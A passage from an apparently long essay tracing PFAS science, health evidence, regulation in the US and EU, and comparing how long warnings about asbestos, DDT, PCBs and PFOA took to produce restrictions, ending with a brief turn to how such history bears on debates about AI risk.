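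Taves and two colleagues followed this up in 1976 by testing blood from 106 people in five American cities. The amount of organic fluorine in the blood did not depend on how much fluoride was in a city's water. They purified enough of the substance to examine its structure, which resembled that of PFOA, and suggested that it came from consumer products such as fabric treatments. 3M and DuPont soon found fluorine compounds in their own workers' blood, but outside scientists did little further work on the discovery for two decades.

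Equipment was one reason PFAS went unnoticed in wildlife. The method used to find PCBs alongside DDT in Swedish eagles works only on substances that evaporate easily when heated, and PFOA and PFOS do not evaporate easily enough. Laboratories already searching wildlife for chlorinated chemicals therefore had almost no chance of finding PFAS by accident. They needed instruments that separate substances in liquid and then weigh their fragments, and these became common only in the 1990s.

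In 2001 John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan published the first global survey of PFOS in wildlife. They found it in bald eagles, polar bears, albatrosses and seals, including animals from the Arctic and the North Pacific. Levels were higher near industrial regions, and higher in mink and eagles than in the fish they ate. The survey showed that PFOS had spread worldwide and could biomagnify. It did not show that PFOS had harmed wildlife, and Giesy and Kannan noted that the levels were below those known to injure laboratory animals.

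### The C8 study

The largest study of PFAS and human health came out of a lawsuit. DuPont had used PFOA, which it called C8, since 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The chemical got into the drinking water of six districts along the Ohio River, and residents sued. Under a settlement, DuPont paid $70 million for a health survey and agreed to fund a panel of three epidemiologists, whom both sides chose.

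Between August 2005 and August 2006, 69,030 people gave blood and answered questions about their health. Their median PFOA level was 28 micrograms per litre, compared with about 4 in the general American population. But a single blood test taken in 2005 gives little information about exposure in 1975. It can also mislead, because failing kidneys may remove less PFOA, so kidney disease may be the cause of a high level rather than the result.

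The panel therefore estimated each person's past exposure by combining records of the plant's emissions with models of wind, river flow and groundwater, then matching the results to where the person had lived and worked. Its researchers interviewed more than 32,000 adults, checked reported diseases against medical records, and compared people with higher and lower estimated exposure. Exposure depended largely on which water supply people happened to have, so differences in exposure were less likely to reflect differences in diet or wealth.

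Under the settlement, the panel had to decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" to each disease, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not. In 2011 and 2012 it found such a link for six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis (an inflammation of the bowel), thyroid disease, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link for dozens of others, including diabetes and stroke.

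"More likely than not" is a civil law standard, lower than the one scientists usually apply. In the panel's main cancer study, each 2.7-fold increase in estimated exposure was associated with a 34 per cent higher rate of testicular cancer (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 79 per cent) and a 10 per cent higher rate of kidney cancer (95 per cent confidence interval from 2 per cent lower to 24 per cent higher). The panel also relied on other evidence, including a study of deaths among the plant's workers.

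The survey began more than fifty years after DuPont started using PFOA at the plant, and people who had already died could not take part, so it would tend to miss an excess of cancers that kill quickly. Without the lawsuit, there would probably have been no study on this scale.

### Which health effects are well supported

In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research on PFAS as a whole. It found sufficient evidence that higher exposure is associated with high cholesterol, kidney cancer, reduced growth before and after birth, and a weaker antibody response to vaccines. It rated the evidence as limited for the other four conditions on the C8 panel's list. An association does not prove a cause, and even for the four better-supported findings there are questions about cause or about how much they matter for health.

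Many studies have found somewhat higher cholesterol in people with more PFOA in their blood. Yet cholesterol fell in a small trial that gave cancer patients very large doses of PFOA as an experimental drug. The effect may differ at low doses, or something else, such as the way the body recycles bile, may raise both PFOA and cholesterol levels. The C8 panel found no probable link between PFOA and heart disease, the main reason doctors worry about cholesterol.

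The effect on birth weight is small, about 10 grams for each additional microgram of PFOA per litre of the mother's blood. Studies that took blood early in pregnancy found a smaller effect than those that took it late. This suggests part of the association comes from changes in the mother's blood volume and kidneys during pregnancy, which can affect both PFOA levels and the baby's growth.

The best-known vaccine study followed 587 children in the Faroe Islands. Philippe Grandjean and colleagues measured PFAS in their blood at age five and their antibodies against tetanus and diphtheria at seven. A doubling of the combined PFAS level was associated with roughly half the antibody level. Faroese families also eat whale meat that contains PCBs, which may weaken the immune system too, but adjusting for PCBs did not remove the association. Several studies in other countries have since linked PFAS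 to weaker antibody responses, though not always for the same vaccines or the same PFAS.

Regulators disagree about what the vaccine findings mean for health. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority based its safe limit for four PFAS in food on them. A year later, Australia and New Zealand's food regulator judged the research too uncertain to base a limit on. Studies that count children's infections have given mixed results. A lower antibody level is a plausible early sign of harm, but nobody has shown how many extra illnesses it causes.

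Evidence beyond the C8 study strengthens the link between PFOA and kidney cancer. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute compared blood that 324 Americans had given years before developing the disease with blood from 324 people who had not developed it. The quarter of participants with the most PFOA in their blood had 2.6 times the odds of kidney cancer of the quarter with the least (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.2). A later study of a more ethnically diverse group found no overall association with PFOA, so the size of the risk at ordinary exposures remains uncertain.

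In 2023 the WHO's cancer agency classified PFOA as "carcinogenic to humans", the same category as asbestos and PCBs. But it rated the evidence of cancer in people as limited, and relied on animal experiments and on biological changes in exposed people. It placed PFOS two categories lower, as "possibly carcinogenic". No study of PFAS has found an excess of cancer close to the excess of lung cancer that Doll found among 113 asbestos workers.

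### From PFOA to GenX and trifluoroacetic acid

In 2000 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, PFOA and related chemicals. DuPont, which had bought its PFOA from 3M, then began making its own. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight large companies to phase PFOA out by 2015. The phase-outs reduced people's exposure to both chemicals. Between 1999 and 2018 the average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 per cent and that of PFOA by more than 70 per cent.

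Customers still wanted waterproof jackets and non-stick pans, so manufacturers switched to PFAS with shorter carbon chains. 3M changed its Scotchgard fabric protector to chemicals based on PFBS, which has four carbon atoms, and other companies turned to six-carbon chains. These mostly leave the body in weeks, but a person who keeps drinking water that contains them replaces what the body clears. The short chains also last as long in the environment as the chemicals they replaced, travel more easily through soil, and move more readily into crops. They are harder to remove from water because they pass through carbon filters sooner.

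DuPont replaced the PFOA it used to make Teflon and similar plastics with a product it called GenX. The main ingredient, HFPO-DA, has six carbon atoms, with an oxygen atom in the chain. In 2009 the EPA allowed DuPont to make GenX on condition that the company captured nearly all its releases. Researchers later found an average of 631 nanograms of GenX per litre (parts per trillion) in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, downstream of the company's Fayetteville plant. The finding became public in 2017, after the plant had passed to Chemours, a DuPont spin-off. Some of the GenX was a by-product that another process at the plant had released since about 1980, and the 2009 conditions did not cover by-products.

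Researchers tested the blood of 344 people in nearby Wilmington and found no GenX, probably because the body clears it within days and releases into the river had already fallen. They did find several related chemicals from the plant that were little known outside it. A test for GenX alone would have suggested that residents had little exposure to the new chemicals.

It is hard to say whether GenX is safer than PFOA, because scientists have studied GenX much less. In 2021 the EPA estimated a safe daily dose of GenX at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, based mainly on liver damage in mice. Its figure for PFOA, set in 2016, was 20, so the replacement looked more toxic than the original. In 2024, after reviewing studies of people, the EPA lowered the PFOA figure to 0.03. It made this nearly 700-fold cut because researchers had learned more about PFOA, and they have no comparable human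 studies of GenX.

When a new chemical replaces an old one, the new one has a cleaner record because people have not yet used it for decades. American law gives the EPA 90 days to review a new industrial chemical and does not require a standard set of safety tests beforehand. Manufacturers also have an incentive to choose a replacement with a similar structure, since it can often do the same job in the same machines. In PFAS, the carbon-fluorine bonds that produce the property customers want also make the chemicals persist.

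Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is the shortest of these acids, with only two carbon atoms. Factories make some on purpose, but much of the TFA in rain forms when other fluorinated chemicals, especially refrigerants, break down. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs to protect the ozone layer. HFCs proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, so carmakers replaced the HFC in car air conditioners with HFO-1234yf. This gas breaks down in about two weeks and barely warms the climate, but nearly all of it turns into TFA, compared with 7 to 20 per cent of the HFC it replaced.

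TFA is much less toxic than PFOA, and people excrete it quickly. A scientific panel that advises the parties to the ozone treaty has judged that the expected amounts pose minimal risk for the rest of this century. Hans Peter Arp and colleagues argued in 2024 that this judgment is too relaxed, because TFA levels are rising in rain, drinking water and crops and no natural process removes it at a useful rate. German authorities have proposed classifying TFA as harmful to unborn children after rabbits given it in an experiment had offspring with deformed eyes, though the doses were far above what people get from water.

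TFA is therefore a possible but unproven case of regrettable substitution. Even if TFA turns out to be harmful, replacing CFCs was worthwhile because the ozone layer is recovering. Successful replacements also attract less attention than failures. For instance, many airports now use fluorine-free firefighting foams, which avoid the persistence problem. The history of PFAS shows that replacing a chemical with a close relative is risky, but not that every substitute fails.

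### Drinking-water limits in the United States

In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in American drinking water. The limits are 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each for PFHxS, HFPO-DA and PFNA, a nine-carbon relative of PFOA (Jones 2026, *PFAS Regulation Changes Test Water Safety*). By the formula above, water at the PFOA limit would eventually raise the PFOA in a person's blood by about 0.5 micrograms per litre, about a third of the typical American level in 2017–18.

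The rule also limits mixtures through a hazard index, which adds each chemical's concentration as a share of a level considered safe:

PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + HFPO-DA/10 + PFBS/2000

All concentrations are in parts per trillion, and the total must not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 8 of HFPO-DA meets both individual limits but has a total of 1.6, so it fails the mixture test. Without this test, a supply could contain several PFAS just below their limits and still comply.

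The 2024 rule gave water systems until 2027 to finish initial testing and until April 2029 to meet the limits. On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed keeping the limits for PFOA and PFOS but letting water systems ask for two more years, until 2031, to meet them. The EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) says many systems need the time to test water, build treatment plants and find money. A second proposal would remove the limits on PFHxS, PFNA, HFPO-DA and the mixtures. According to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026), neither proposal was final as of 21 November 2026, so the 2024 rule still applied.

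The EPA told a federal appeals court in Washington in September 2025 that these limits should be removed because the agency had not followed the law's rules on public comment when it set them. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the court refused in January 2026 to strike the limits down without a full hearing, and in March refused to put that part of the case on hold. The court heard arguments on 18 September in the lawsuit by water utilities and industry groups challenging the 2024 rule.

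If the EPA adopts both proposals, the United States will have national limits on PFOA and PFOS, which its main manufacturers have already given up, but none on the chemical that replaced PFOA in making Teflon. Controls on the older chemicals are also firmer elsewhere in American law. Quinn (2026) reports in *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA's PFAS hazardous designation* that in August 2026 judges upheld the listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites.

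The EU sets a looser limit of 100 parts per trillion for the total of 20 PFAS. The European Court of Auditors found that water suppliers largely meet the EU limits, but meeting a limit of 100 is weak evidence that the water would meet a limit of 4. The court also found that a third of member states add stricter or broader limits of their own.

### One chemical at a time or the whole family

The Stockholm Convention listed PFOS in 2009, PFOA in 2019, PFHxS in 2022 and a group of longer-chain relatives in 2025. Each listing also covers many chemicals that break down into the named substance. But manufacturers can still introduce an unlisted relative faster than an expert committee can collect evidence against it. Many scientists and environmental groups therefore want governments to regulate all PFAS together.

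Their main argument rests on persistence. Suppose a country releases 3 tonnes of a chemical every year. If the environment clears 7 per cent of the accumulated load each year, as in the PCB model, the load levels off at 3/0.07, or about 43 tonnes. If the environment clears nothing, the load reaches 300 tonnes after a century and continues to rise. Unless the releases stop, it will eventually reach any level that turns out to be harmful, and stopping them later will not bring it down.

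The main objection is that persistence is not itself a harm, since sand also lasts indefinitely. Chemical companies argue that regulators should not treat a gas, an acid and a solid plastic alike just because they share a type of chemical bond, and should restrict a substance only after showing that it poses a risk. Toxicity does vary enormously within the family, but the objection is a weaker answer to the accumulation argument, because PFOA and PFOS had already spread worldwide by the time anyone could show what they did to people.

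Industry's best case is for fluoropolymers, solid plastics such as Teflon. Their molecules are too large to pass into cells, they do not dissolve in water, and surgeons have used artificial blood vessels made from them for decades. In 2018 Barbara Henry and colleagues, several of whom worked for manufacturers, argued that fluoropolymers meet accepted criteria for "polymers of low concern". Makers of computer chips, batteries and fuel cells also use fluoropolymers where heat or acid would destroy other plastics.

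Rainer Lohmann and colleagues replied in 2020 that a finished pan may be harmless, but making or disposing of it is not. The worst contamination supports their argument because it came from production. Washington Works used PFOA to make fluoropolymers, and the Fayetteville plant made GenX for fluoropolymer production at other sites. The industry answers that factories can capture their emissions or use processing aids without fluorine, and some manufacturers have begun to do so. These measures would remove much of the problem in production, but a regulator would have to check every factory, including those abroad that supply imported plastic, and someone would still have to dispose of the products safely.

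The essential-use approach is a middle course between banning everything and proving each case separately. It comes from the ozone treaty, which let countries continue some uses of CFCs, such as asthma inhalers, until alternatives were ready. A use is essential if society needs it for health, safety or basic functioning and no acceptable alternative exists. Ski wax is not essential because society doesn't need it for any of these purposes. Repellent coatings on everyday rain jackets mostly don't need PFAS, because other coatings repel water well enough, though not oil. A seal in a chip factory may meet both conditions. In 2020 the EU committed to phasing out all PFAS except in uses proven essential to society, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*.

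The test shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the user. Companies object that officials are poorly placed to decide what society needs, and that a small supplier may not know that a part it buys contains PFAS. But testing each chemical's toxicity separately also requires officials to make difficult judgements, and would take far longer because more than 1,400 PFAS are in use.

### The proposed European restriction

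Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed an EU-wide restriction on PFAS in January 2023. It would cover the manufacture, sale and use of more than 10,000 substances, according to Textination's *ECHA announces timeline for PFAS restriction evaluation* (2025). Medicines and pesticides that contain PFAS as active ingredients would remain under their own laws. The five countries estimated that, without a restriction, about 4.4 million tonnes of PFAS would enter the environment over 30 years.

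Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) have assessed the plan. In an opinion adopted on 2 March 2026, the risk committee confirmed that PFAS are hazardous and that existing rules do not control their emissions well enough. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* describes the opinion as favouring a full ban on scientific grounds. The economic committee preferred a ban with exemptions for particular uses. Its chair, María Ottati, told AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, that the exemptions would cover uses where "an immediate ban would, on balance, lead to more negative than positive impacts."

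The exemptions could be wide. The committees examined manufacturing and 14 sectors in detail, including textiles, cosmetics, medical devices and electronics. Eight more sectors, including military equipment, explosives, seals and printing, were added to the plan after the first public consultation, and neither committee assessed them in the same depth. *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (De la Flor Tejero, 2026) reported that the economic committee's draft opinion recommended a temporary exemption for every use in those eight sectors until they are evaluated. *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS* (2026), from EEB, a federation of environmental groups, calls for few exemptions, all with strict time limits.

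Enforcement is another weakness. The risk committee wants companies with exemptions to label products, monitor their sites and report what they use. The economic committee doubted that authorities could easily enforce these requirements. Its doubts are reasonable, because the European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states don't check compliance with the PFAS restrictions already in EU chemicals law. A ban on thousands of substances with dozens of exemptions would be harder to enforce than a ban on PFOA.

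The economic committee's final opinion, adopted on 19 November 2026, ended the scientific evaluation, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) explains that the European Commission must first draft the legislation, which member states will then consider. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can examine the draft before it becomes law. The final text will settle the exemptions and how long companies have to comply. Some countries are moving sooner. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026, and Sweden plans to ban them in everyday products, according to Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing 'forever chemicals' sooner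 than EU* (2026).

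## Who knew what, and how long action took

The European restriction on PFAS will come at least 66 years after DuPont's chief toxicologist advised colleagues to handle the company's Teflon processing chemicals "with extreme care". People often describe such a history as harm discovered too late, a phrase that covers three situations: nobody knew about the harm, a company knew and kept quiet, or the warning was public but the people who could have acted on it did not. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to its 2001 volume of case studies describes many examples of the last kind, including "loud and late" warnings that people ignored.

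Even a careful society would have suffered harm that nobody could have foreseen. If someone had evidence of a real risk but nobody acted on it in time, the case is a missed warning, and better institutions might have prevented the harm. One substance can fit both descriptions, because it can do several kinds of harm and people learn about them at different times.

### Warnings in print

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, wrote in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers. Under a microscope its particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. A year later Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a man of 33 whose lungs were badly diseased after fourteen years in an asbestos factory. The man said ten people had been working in his room when he started and he was the only one still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906. *Asbestos: from 'magic'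 to malevolent mineral* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001), a European Environment Agency case study, reports that nobody checked the man's story and that the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

Merewether and Price (1930), a doctor and an engineer in the British factory inspectorate, carried out the first health survey of asbestos workers. They studied 363 workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter. None of those with less than four years in the job had it, compared with 66 per cent of those with twenty years or more. The true rates were probably higher, because the survey left out people already too ill to work. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not protect the men who cut and fitted the finished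 products. According to Gee and Greenberg, there were only two prosecutions before 1969.

DDT also came with a public warning. In August 1945 the US Fish and Wildlife Service (1945) praised the insecticide as an outstanding scientific achievement but cautioned that it could do considerable damage to wildlife and beneficial insects. The next year two of the agency's biologists, Cottam and Higgins (1946), called DDT a "two-edged sword" in *DDT: Its Effect on Fish and Wildlife*. They had run field trials, mainly in Maryland and Pennsylvania. The Fish and Wildlife Service (1946) announced their results and warned that fish and crabs would suffer widespread and severe damage unless sprayers kept to the lowest doses that controlled insects. American use of DDT nevertheless kept rising until the late 1950s.

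The early evidence on PCBs was public too, though few people outside industrial medicine would have read it. In 1936 two American doctors described acne-like sores in workers who made PCBs. In 1937 Cecil Drinker of Harvard, who was investigating the deaths of three workers exposed to chlorinated waxes, reported that compounds of this kind damaged rats' livers. Manufacturers, including Monsanto, discussed the findings with him that year. Nobody suggested that PCBs might reach wildlife, and the manufacturers treated the problem as one of factory hygiene, to be solved with better ventilation and clean overalls.

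### What companies kept to themselves

By the 1930s the American asbestos industry could not hide asbestosis from doctors, but it could still keep the subject out of its own trade press. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* records a 1927 compensation claim by a Massachusetts factory foreman and a January 1928 editorial on the disease in the country's leading medical journal. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos, for permission to publish an article on asbestosis. A 1978 news report reposted by Common Dreams (2024) quotes her letter as saying, "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing". Simpson then wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the asbestos company Johns-Manville, that the less said about asbestos, the better.

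These letters show Simpson keeping findings from people in his own trade. Merewether and Price had published those findings five years earlier, so the letters aren't evidence that he knew more than scientists did. The evidence of private knowledge is stronger for lung cancer. According to *Protecting the workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998), the leading asbestos firms knew by the 1940s of an unusual rise in lung cancer deaths among their workers. Richard Doll's 1955 study, which confirmed the link, began at the invitation of Turner Brothers, which owned the factory he studied. The company's directors then tried to stop him from publishing.

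Monsanto's papers on PCBs show a shorter period of secrecy, a few years rather than decades, during which its private view was well ahead of its public statements. In September 1969, nearly three years after Sören Jensen's discovery of PCBs in Swedish wildlife became public, the company set up a committee on the problem. The committee's minutes listed continued sales and profits first among its aims. In notes from the same year, staff considered leaving the business, selling as much as possible while doing nothing else, or selling PCBs only for use in sealed equipment. Monsanto chose roughly the last option. From 1970 it withdrew PCBs from uses such as paint and copy paper, and in 1977 it stopped making them, two years before the American ban.

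PFOA is the clearest case of concealment. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares published research with 39 documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained through lawsuits. The documents date from 1961 to 2006 and come mostly from DuPont and 3M. The 1961 report, by the toxicologist Dorothy Hood, found that low doses of the chemicals used to disperse Teflon enlarged rats' livers. A 1970 DuPont memo described PFOA as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 two dogs died two days after a single dose of 450 milligrams. DuPont did not publish these results.

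In 1981 DuPont learned that two of eight babies born to exposed workers had defects of the eyes or face. If about 3 per cent of all babies have a serious defect, two or more affected babies in a group of eight would occur by chance roughly one time in 45. A rat study had also pointed to eye damage. DuPont moved women out of jobs that involved PFOA, but in answers prepared for employees it denied there was any evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at the company. The C8 panel later found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects, so PFOA may not have caused these. But DuPont could not have known that in 1981, and its silence kept outside scientists from investigating.

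Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew PFOA was toxic forty years before the public health community did. They count from the poisoning of laboratory animals in 1970 to the C8 panel's findings about disease in people. But 3M's medical director published a study showing fluorochemicals in workers' blood in 1980, and papers on liver damage in animals followed during the decade. The minimum gap in the researchers' own timeline, 21 years, is a safer figure. Their 39 documents were also chosen for a lawsuit and cannot show everything the companies thought. Still, the evidence consistently indicates that the companies knew first, including about contamination of wildlife. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* notes that 3M researchers had found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, a quarter of a century before independent scientists published the first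 global survey of PFOS in animals.

DDT has no well-known equivalent of these papers. Many companies made it, and most of the important evidence against it came from government and university scientists who published what they found.

### What nobody knew

Some of the worst harms surprised everyone. Cottam and Higgins warned about animals that DDT killed directly. They could not have known that it would also thin the shells of falcons' eggs. The thinning began the year their circular appeared and went unrecognised for two decades. Before 1960, few doctors inside or outside the asbestos industry had reason to think that a few months near the dust could cause mesothelioma forty years later. PCBs had been spreading through the Baltic for at least twenty years before a chemist could identify them in an eagle.

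A company is sometimes responsible for its own ignorance, because it can choose not to test, or stop testing when results look bad, and later say truthfully that it did not know. Monsanto sold PCBs for about three decades before it commissioned long-term feeding studies in animals. In 1978 DuPont's physician was "disturbed" to find borderline liver results in 60 per cent of 31 workers exposed to PFOA. A further check found high liver enzymes far more often in exposed workers than in others. The company then sent the samples to two laboratories, adopted the looser of their two definitions of normal, and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

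### Measuring the delay

The table shows the number of years from the first credible warning to scientific acceptance, and from acceptance to the first major restriction. PFOA represents PFAS because most of the internal documents are about it.

| Substance | First credible warning | Scientific acceptance | First major restriction | Warning to acceptance | Acceptance to restriction | Total | Total if the count starts with the harm behind the restriction |
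|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930 | 1983 | 32 years | 53 years | 85 years | 23 years |
| DDT | 1945 | 1970 | 1972 | 25 years | 2 years | 27 years | 5 years |
| PCBs | 1936 | 1968 | 1979 | 32 years | 11 years | 43 years | 13 years |
| PFOA | 1961 (internal) | 2012 | 2019 | 51 years | 7 years | 58 years | 8 years |

A warning counts as credible here if a competent observer, in public or in private, linked the substance to harm in people or animals. The warnings used are Deane's report on asbestos, the Fish and Wildlife Service's caution about DDT, the doctors' paper on PCB workers and Hood's rat study on PFAS. When the harm was accepted is a matter of judgement. The dates used, in the same order, are those of the survey by Merewether and Price, the feeding experiments that confirmed that DDE thins eggshells, the Yusho poisoning in Japan and the C8 panel's last findings.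 The restrictions used are Iceland's asbestos ban, the American bans on DDT and PCBs, and the Stockholm Convention's listing of PFOA.

Other choices are easy to defend. If Britain's dust rules of 1931 count as a major restriction, action on asbestos followed acceptance by one year. If only Britain's 1999 ban counts, the total rises to 101 years. Counting Sweden's 1972 ban on open uses of PCBs would take seven years off the PCB row. The starting dates can also be wrong. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* says that a skin disease had been described in PCB workers by 1899, which would add 37 years, but it also dates industrial production to 1929, so the patients of 1899 must have been handling other chlorine compounds.

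The last column makes the biggest difference, shortening the delays by a factor of three to seven. It counts from the first public evidence of the harm that did most to bring about the restriction: mesothelioma in 1960, thin eggshells in 1967, PCBs in wildlife in 1966, and the C8 panel's first findings in 2011. Critics of industry will naturally quote 85 years for asbestos and defenders 23, and neither figure is false. The longer one includes decades when people knew that asbestos caused asbestosis but had not yet linked it to mesothelioma. But dust controls strict enough to prevent asbestosis, applied to builders as well as factory workers, would also have prevented many cancers that nobody had yet connected with asbestos.

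Gee and Greenberg cite a study done for Greenpeace which estimated that the Netherlands would have had some 34,000 fewer asbestos victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 rather than in 1993. Experts had already accepted the link with mesothelioma by 1965. The Dutch Ministry of Health and Social Security expected a total of 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace had an obvious interest in a large number, and the estimate depends on how quickly users would have obeyed a ban.

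### Why action lagged

A few companies profit from a harmful product and know exactly what a restriction would cost them, while the harm is spread over many people, most of whom do not know they are victims. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, when its compensation for widows of men with asbestosis could be as little as £1 a week, a scale that had hardly changed since the 1930s. Workers needed their jobs and often sided with their employers. Penalties were also small. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.45 million, including money for environmental projects, to settle the American government's complaint that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA. The sum was less than 2 per cent of one year's revenue from products that depended on the chemical.

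By 1918, twelve years before the survey by Merewether and Price, North American insurers were already refusing to cover asbestos workers. They had no better evidence than the factory inspectors, but they had more reason to pay attention because they would have to pay if the suspicion proved right, and they could turn away customers without proof.

Regulators needed proof, or thought they did. When the British inspectorate looked into asbestos again in 1917, it found no further evidence and took no action. Latency made this standard almost impossible to meet. Murray, who had described the dying man and his nine dead workmates, also told the 1906 inquiry that factories were taking more care over dust, so the disease was less likely in future. Factory owners could say the same in 1930 and again in 1955, because the people falling ill had breathed the dust of twenty or thirty years before. Evidence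 about the newer conditions arrived decades later, too late for the workers exposed to them, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

Healthy survivors made the harm harder to recognise. Deane noticed in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old hands who seem to thrive on it. When Gee visited British asbestos plants as a trade union adviser in the 1980s, workers cited the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party as evidence that the work was safe, but this left out those who had died.

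Manufacturers also understood that demands for proof could work in their favour. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* quotes industry documents that set out a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS. Gaber and colleagues found less evidence of such strategies in their collection than historians have found in tobacco companies' papers. They mostly found unpublished results. When hardly anyone outside a company has studied a chemical, withholding results is easier than disputing the science.

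American law then protected chemicals already in use. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but let them keep selling about 62,000 existing ones without testing them. The EPA could order tests only if it showed that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. That is hard to show for a chemical nobody has tested. The existing chemicals included PFOA, PFOS and asbestos. The Act itself required the EPA to ban PCBs, which is largely why the American ban on PCBs came ten years before the EPA's first attempt to ban asbestos. Pesticides such as DDT came under a separate law. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to review existing chemicals. The European Union had a similar exemption for about 100,000 substances until it replaced its chemicals law in 2007.

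Some of the delay was reasonable. Asbestos curtains and insulation saved people from fires, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* said it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw a material that could save more lives than it endangered. The journal badly underestimated the deaths and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. Many American oil refineries had been using mineral wool since the 1940s. But a sensible government weighs a product's benefits before banning it, and DDT's benefits were very large.

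### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and other products depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

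PCBs fit Collingridge's dilemma well, because their harm was discovered only after they had become hard to control. When Jensen identified them in wildlife, power companies had been filling transformers with them for more than thirty years, and much of that equipment is still waiting for disposal. Asbestos fits less well. By 1930 the British government had good evidence that it caused a fatal disease, and the industry was still small enough to control fairly easily, but the government made little use of what it knew. The industry had employed 3,762 people at the 1921 census, and imports were about 19,000 tons a year in the 1920s, compared with 190,000 tonnes in 1973. The harm from PFOA was also known early, but only inside two companies. People did a good deal to bring about the delays with asbestos and PFOA, which the dilemma makes sound unavoidable.

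DDT differs in the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of giving up an established technology. The 1972 ban hurt American farmers much less than a ban in 1950 would have, because by 1972 they could manage without DDT. How hard a product is to give up depends on what can replace it, so giving it up can get easier with time. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct cheaply. Long latency prevents quick detection and persistence prevents cheap correction, which is why mistakes about asbestos and PFAS are so serious.

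### Is it only hindsight?

The historian Peter Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, argues that critics of the British factory inspectors have used hindsight to pick out early warnings about asbestos from old reports. In the inspectors' annual report for 1899, asbestos takes up less than six lines out of 536 pages. Thomas Oliver's *Dangerous Trades* (1902), a standard work of 891 pages, mentions it once. As late as 1929, a chest specialist could find nothing about asbestos in the textbooks on lung disease. On this reading, the delay was about three years, from February 1928, when a clear case reached the inspectorate, to the regulations of 1931. The inspectorate opened an inquiry within weeks of the case and had a full report by March 1930.

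Bartrip is right that a busy official in 1899 had no special reason to pick asbestos out of the many dusts in the report, and 1898 is an early starting date for the table. His argument is weaker for 1906. Murray's patient had named a room, a factory and nine dead colleagues, and a clerk could have checked the story in a week or two. It is fair to judge a warning by whether it justified a short inquiry at the time, whatever the answer turned out to be, and this one did.

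The argument also has less force after 1931. Bartrip replies in his *Rejoinder* to two critics that the regulators acted on what they knew, that Doll and other authorities believed the rules were working, and that nobody had shown the danger of light exposure before the 1960s. That is a reasonable defence of the rules as written, but not of their enforcement, which amounted to two prosecutions in 37 years. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Turner & Newall, which owned Turner Brothers, supported Bartrip's historical work and gave him free access to its archive, and Gee had advised a trade union.

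Company papers show that Simpson asked for silence about asbestos in 1935 and that DuPont moved women away from PFOA in 1981. Both took the evidence seriously at the time, so criticism of them does not depend on hindsight.

The objection is strongest when such histories are used to decide how to treat the next warning. For its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked the experts who wrote its case studies to identify the dates of the early warnings. Its fourteen cases were mostly known disasters, so there was nearly always a warning to find. The agency acknowledged in its second volume, published in 2013, that most of its cases were missed warnings and that the first volume had left a gap by not analysing false alarms. A regulator who read the caution about DDT in 1945 would also have had cautions about many other products. Whether it would have been wise to act on all of them depends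 on how many were wrong.

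## How often warnings about chemicals were false

People who dismiss fears about AI because earlier fears came to nothing are relying on an estimate of how often warnings are wrong. They often cite coffee as an example. In "The Doomers Were Right" (2025), the blogger algon33 notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to past fears about coffee.

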